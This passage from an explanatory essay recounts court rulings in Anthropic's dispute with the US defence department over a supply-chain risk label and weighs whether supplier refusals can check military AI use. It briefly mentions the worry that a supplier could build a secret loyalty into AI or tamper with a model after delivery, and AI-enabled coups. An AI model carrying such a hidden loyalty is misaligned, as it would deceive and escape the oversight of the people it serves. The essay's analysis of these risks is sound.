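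The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

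The Washington court reached a different result under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented from the September ruling.

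On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

### What a supplier's refusal can do

Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can say no, but that it may lose a lot of business by doing so. The company told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the September ruling stands, other companies will have to consider that risk before they refuse.

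The government still had other sources of AI after the refusal. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department could turn to many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. As Nixon found in 1973, one refusal achieves little if someone else will do the job. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent companies, so that no single company can build a secret loyalty into all of it. This is a sensible protection against a disloyal supplier, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses for good reasons.

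Suppliers could be a stronger check if several refused together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in their personal capacities and did not commit their employers to anything.

A supplier also has fewer chances to refuse than a soldier does. The Alpha officers could decide on the night, when they knew which building they had to storm and who was inside. Anthropic had to decide before it signed a contract, without knowing what the military would later do. Because it could not watch the software once it was in use, the company might never find out if a government secretly broke the terms.

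It is also not obvious that a company should hold such a veto. Nobody elects its executives, and Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Congress could instead write the two restrictions into law. The law would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude both restricted uses. Enforcing it would still require inspectors with access to the military's systems, and officials willing to report what they found.
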